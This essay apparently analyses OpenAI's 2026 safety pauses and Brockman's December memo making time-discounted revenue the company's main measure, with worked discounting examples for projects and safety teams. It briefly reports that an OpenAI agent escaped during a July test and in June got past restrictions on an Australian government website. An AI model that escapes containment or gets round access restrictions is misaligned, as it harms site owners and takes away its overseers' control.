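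The second pause is better evidence than the first that OpenAI accepted harm to its business for the sake of safety. It was longer and began in the month when OpenAI was asking private investors for $30 billion. By announcing it, OpenAI disclosed to those investors that the August fixes had failed. A company concerned only with appearances might have repaired the fault quietly and kept training, though it would have risked a worse scandal if news of the escape had leaked.

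OpenAI's choice of what to keep running fits both the commercial and the safety explanations for the pause. It delayed future models but kept running the products that already earned money. It also had a safety reason to keep them running, because it had switched off its usual product safeguards for the July test and believed they would have prevented the attack. By OpenAI's own analysis, customers' agents were therefore less dangerous than the ones in its research systems.

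Knowing how OpenAI behaves when outsiders are unaware of a problem would help separate the motives. In June one of its agents got past restrictions on an Australian government website, and the authorities heard about it only in September. Continuing to train would suggest that OpenAI's leaders cared more about publicity than the danger if they knew about the breach in June, but not if they found it later while going through old records. Minutes or forecasts from July would be more useful, particularly if they showed leaders accepting a specific loss of revenue or discussing the listing. If OpenAI withheld one of the strong internal models that worry staff while revenue was about $10 billion below target, that would also be hard to explain commercially.

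Safety concerns and business interests both seem to have contributed to the first pause, and the evidence so far doesn't show which mattered more. The Astra decision and the second pause give more support to the safety explanation, but they don't show that OpenAI would accept a long delay that hurt its sales.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI has not published a figure for lost revenue. It wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a spokesperson said that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks". Outside experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the cost of the delayed training, and even its upper end equals only about three hours of OpenAI's expected cash shortfall for 2026.

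The revenue OpenAI lost from Astra's delay depends on how much the model would have added to sales and how late it arrived. In August OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $40 billion, or $770 million a week, so each week's delay cost nearly $8 million for every 1% that Astra would have added to sales. A four-week delay to a model that would have raised sales by 10% would have cost about $300 million. The 10% and the four weeks are both guesses, and some customers may have bought later, which would reduce the loss.

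The pauses did not visibly hurt sales that summer, when customers were buying GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had already trained. Any damage would have appeared later, through weaker or delayed models. But the Journal's sources did not cite the pauses as a reason for the autumn plateau.

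## The December 2026 memo on revenue

On 3 December 2026, with revenue nearly 20% below target, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company's "north star" was now "time-discounted revenue". This means expected revenue, with later revenue counted for less. Bloomberg described the memo the next day and CNBC also saw it, but OpenAI has not published it, so only the parts that reporters quoted or summarised are public.

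### What Brockman asked for

Brockman wanted staff to consider how much revenue a project would bring in before taking it on. He warned them against pursuing "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue", according to Constantin. Someone who uses ChatGPT for free earns OpenAI nothing until they subscribe or an advertiser pays to reach them. Until recently, the company had set goals for such metrics, including a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, which it failed to reach.

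He also told staff to plan for six months ahead instead of two years, because "two years is an eternity in AI". OpenAI's own record fits this view, since the Sora app and the Atlas browser each lasted less than a year. But the company can't plan everything this way, because it depends on data centres that take years to build.

Brockman made exceptions for some slow or expensive work. OpenAI would still make long-term bets such as using AI to develop drugs, and it would keep spending to stay at the frontier of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that OpenAI also still planned to add to its 1.2 billion weekly users.

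The free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT would stay too, but their users might wait longer for new features. *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026) quotes Brockman as writing that OpenAI would "sometimes build for people and companies who can pay for a new capability" first. Neely, a business consultant, advises companies that buy from OpenAI to settle future prices and the features they will get before they renew a contract.

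### How discounting works

Discounting is a standard way to compare sums of money that arrive at different times. A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years, because its owner can use it in the meantime and because the later dollar may never come. The usual formula is:

present value = the sum of R_t / (1 + r)^t

R_t is the revenue that arrives after t years, and r is the yearly discount rate. No report of the memo gives a formula or a rate, and Brockman may have meant the phrase only as a rough guide.

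The choice of rate can decide which project ranks higher. In a hypothetical example, Project A brings in $100 million after six months, and Project B brings in $150 million after two years.

| Yearly discount rate | Project A today | Project B today | Worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $95.3 million | $124.0 million | B |
| 30% | $87.7 million | $88.8 million | B, narrowly |
| 50% | $81.6 million | $66.7 million | A |

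Options A and B are worth the same when (1 + r)^1.5 = 1.5, or at a rate r of about 31%. OpenAI should choose B if the rate is lower than that and A if it is higher.

OpenAI has reasons to use a high rate. It is short of cash, investors have been slow to provide more, and its forecasts have been poor. In February it planned to burn $25 billion in 2026, but by December it expected to burn $45 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by Lichtenberg. Having missed a forecast for the current year by $20 billion, or about 80%, OpenAI should be cautious about revenue it expects in two years.

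Planning only six months ahead is stricter than discounting, however. At a 30% discount rate, Project B is still slightly better than A, but a manager who looks only six months ahead would assign B no value. Staff could follow both instructions by breaking a long project into stages that each earn something within six months. That works for software, which a team can sell in an early version, but much less well for research that earns money only at the end.

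Drug development shows why Brockman needed exceptions. If a drug brought in $10 billion ten years from now, that revenue would be worth about $725 million today at a 30% annual discount rate and about $173 million at 50%. Many ordinary software projects would rank higher by this measure. OpenAI's leaders exempted some work, evidently because they think it is worth more than the measure implies.

Another weakness of using revenue as the measure is that it leaves out costs. One analyst estimated that OpenAI lost money on each Sora clip it sold to developers, but selling more clips would have looked like success if judged by revenue alone. Financial analysts usually avoid this problem by discounting the cash left after costs. OpenAI's leaders may well look at costs separately, but the reported parts of the memo mention only revenue.

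### From users to revenue

A year earlier, Altman had put ChatGPT's quality ahead of advertising income in his "code red" memo, and he wanted the chatbot to rank first on the LM Arena leaderboard. That ranking is a proxy metric by Brockman's definition, and it is even further from revenue than weekly users are, because a better ranking has to attract people to ChatGPT before any of them can pay.

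| | Altman, December 2025 | Simo, March 2026 | Brockman, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | A better ChatGPT | Productivity, especially for businesses | Revenue, and soon |
| Sign of success | Users' reactions and LM Arena votes | More "high-compute users" | Time-discounted revenue |
| Pressure behind it | Google | Anthropic | Scrutiny of a public company |

Brockman's measure changes which users are worth pursuing. At the advertising rate OpenAI reported before the holiday season, each person on the free or Go plan brought in roughly 15 cents a month from ads, so ten million more of them would add about $18 million a year. Codex was earning about $500 a year per weekly user in early 2026, so about 36,000 more Codex users would have added the same amount. A manager with a weekly-user target would much prefer the ten million, but if the target were revenue, the same manager would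 probably pursue the 36,000 Codex users, who are likely to be easier to find.

Much of this continues what Simo had started. She also wanted customers who used ChatGPT for demanding work and would pay for it. OpenAI had already stated a similar principle publicly in *a business that scales with the value of intelligence*: "our business model should scale with the value intelligence delivers". Brockman went further by making revenue the main test of a project and saying openly that people who can pay may come first.

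Brockman was also more open about the IPO than Altman and Simo had been. He told staff that OpenAI was going to become a public company and should "lean into the pressures that correlate with running a disciplined business". The six-month horizon also fits the planned listing. A six-month project started in December 2026 would bring in revenue by June 2027, around the time OpenAI reportedly hopes to list, while a two-year project would bring in none until the end of 2028.

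The IPO therefore explains this memo better than it explains most of OpenAI's earlier decisions. OpenAI's shortage of cash is another explanation, because it would make quick revenue urgent even without a listing.

Brockman still cited user numbers when an interviewer asked him about OpenAI's finances on 8 December. Lichtenberg reports that he said more than a third of the US population used ChatGPT every week and 330 million people asked it about health. He also said that subscriptions had picked up in the fourth quarter, and pointed to advertising. Wide use does not necessarily bring in revenue, however. More than a quarter of ChatGPT's users ask about health, but when OpenAI began testing ads, it kept them out of those conversations.

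In an April column, Semafor argued that gaining users mattered more for OpenAI than increasing sales. It said that if ChatGPT came to connect people's whole digital lives, OpenAI could compete with Apple and Google, a much larger opportunity than Anthropic's market for workplace tools. The column also pointed out that investors had doubted Google and Amazon early on and took years to understand the new ways of measuring their growth.

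This is a serious objection to a high discount rate, which would have counted against both companies when they were young. But OpenAI would need investors willing to wait, and this autumn it had trouble finding them.

There is little evidence of how investors or staff received the memo. AI stocks fell that week, but Constantin attributes the fall to the Wall Street Journal's report on OpenAI's revenue. That report came out on the day Brockman sent the memo, before Bloomberg described it. The published accounts quote no employees reacting to the memo. Staff had been through nearly six reorganisations by August, so some may have doubted that the new priority would last.

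### What is a team worth if it earns nothing?

Time-discounted revenue is hardest to apply to a team that sells nothing, such as one that tests models for catastrophic risks. There are no reports that OpenAI has applied the memo to its safety teams. But managers who did would have to choose what to count, and the result would depend largely on that choice.

The simplest method is to count only the money a team brings in. A safety team's revenue, R_t, is zero in every year, so its present value is zero at any discount rate. Lawyers and accountants also have a present value of zero by this method, but no company preparing for an IPO would dismiss them for that reason, because managers know that other teams' revenue depends on them, even if they never calculate how much.

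A fuller method counts the team's effect on other teams' revenue, adding the losses it prevents and subtracting the cost of the delays it causes. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of causing an incident a year from now that would cost OpenAI $4 billion in sales, and the team's testing cuts that chance to 1%. The testing then prevents an expected loss of $160 million (4% of $4 billion), which is worth about $123 million today at a discount rate of 30%.

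Suppose also that the tests delay the launch by four weeks and that the model's future sales are worth $5 billion today. If every sale simply happens four weeks later, the sales lose about 2% of their value, or $100 million.

| What OpenAI counts | Value of the team today |
|---|---|
| Only the revenue the team brings in | $0 |
| The loss it prevents | $123 million |
| The loss it prevents, minus the delay | $23 million |
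| The same, if the incident would come after two years | minus $5 million |

All the figures are invented, but they show how easily the result changes. Moving the incident one year later makes the team look like a waste of money, although the danger is just as large. So does a small change in the odds, which nobody can estimate to within one percentage point for an unprecedented accident. If testing cut the chance of an incident to 2% instead of 1%, the team would be worth about minus $8 million even with the incident only a year away.

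The cost of the delay is just as uncertain. The estimate that a four-week delay costs only 2% assumes that customers wait. If some sign with Anthropic instead, OpenAI loses those sales altogether, and the delay could cost several times as much. Strong competition therefore makes a safety team look more expensive even when its work has not changed.

Even the fuller method counts only OpenAI's lost sales, so it leaves out most of the harm from the catastrophic accidents that the Preparedness Framework covers, which would fall on people outside the company. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at $50 billion a year forever, that revenue would be worth about $167 billion today at a 30% discount rate. That is the most the company could lose by this measure, however many people were hurt.

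OpenAI could avoid the problem by keeping safety decisions separate from the revenue measure. The Framework already does this on paper, since its thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on what it would earn. But the Framework leaves managers to decide how many people do the testing and how much computing power they get, and those managers now have instructions to put revenue first. Brockman's commercial plans had caused friction over safety before the memo, according to the headline of The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*.

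The exceptions listed in published accounts include drug development and reasoning models, but not safety testing. Brockman may have thought safety testing too obvious to mention, or reporters may have left it out.
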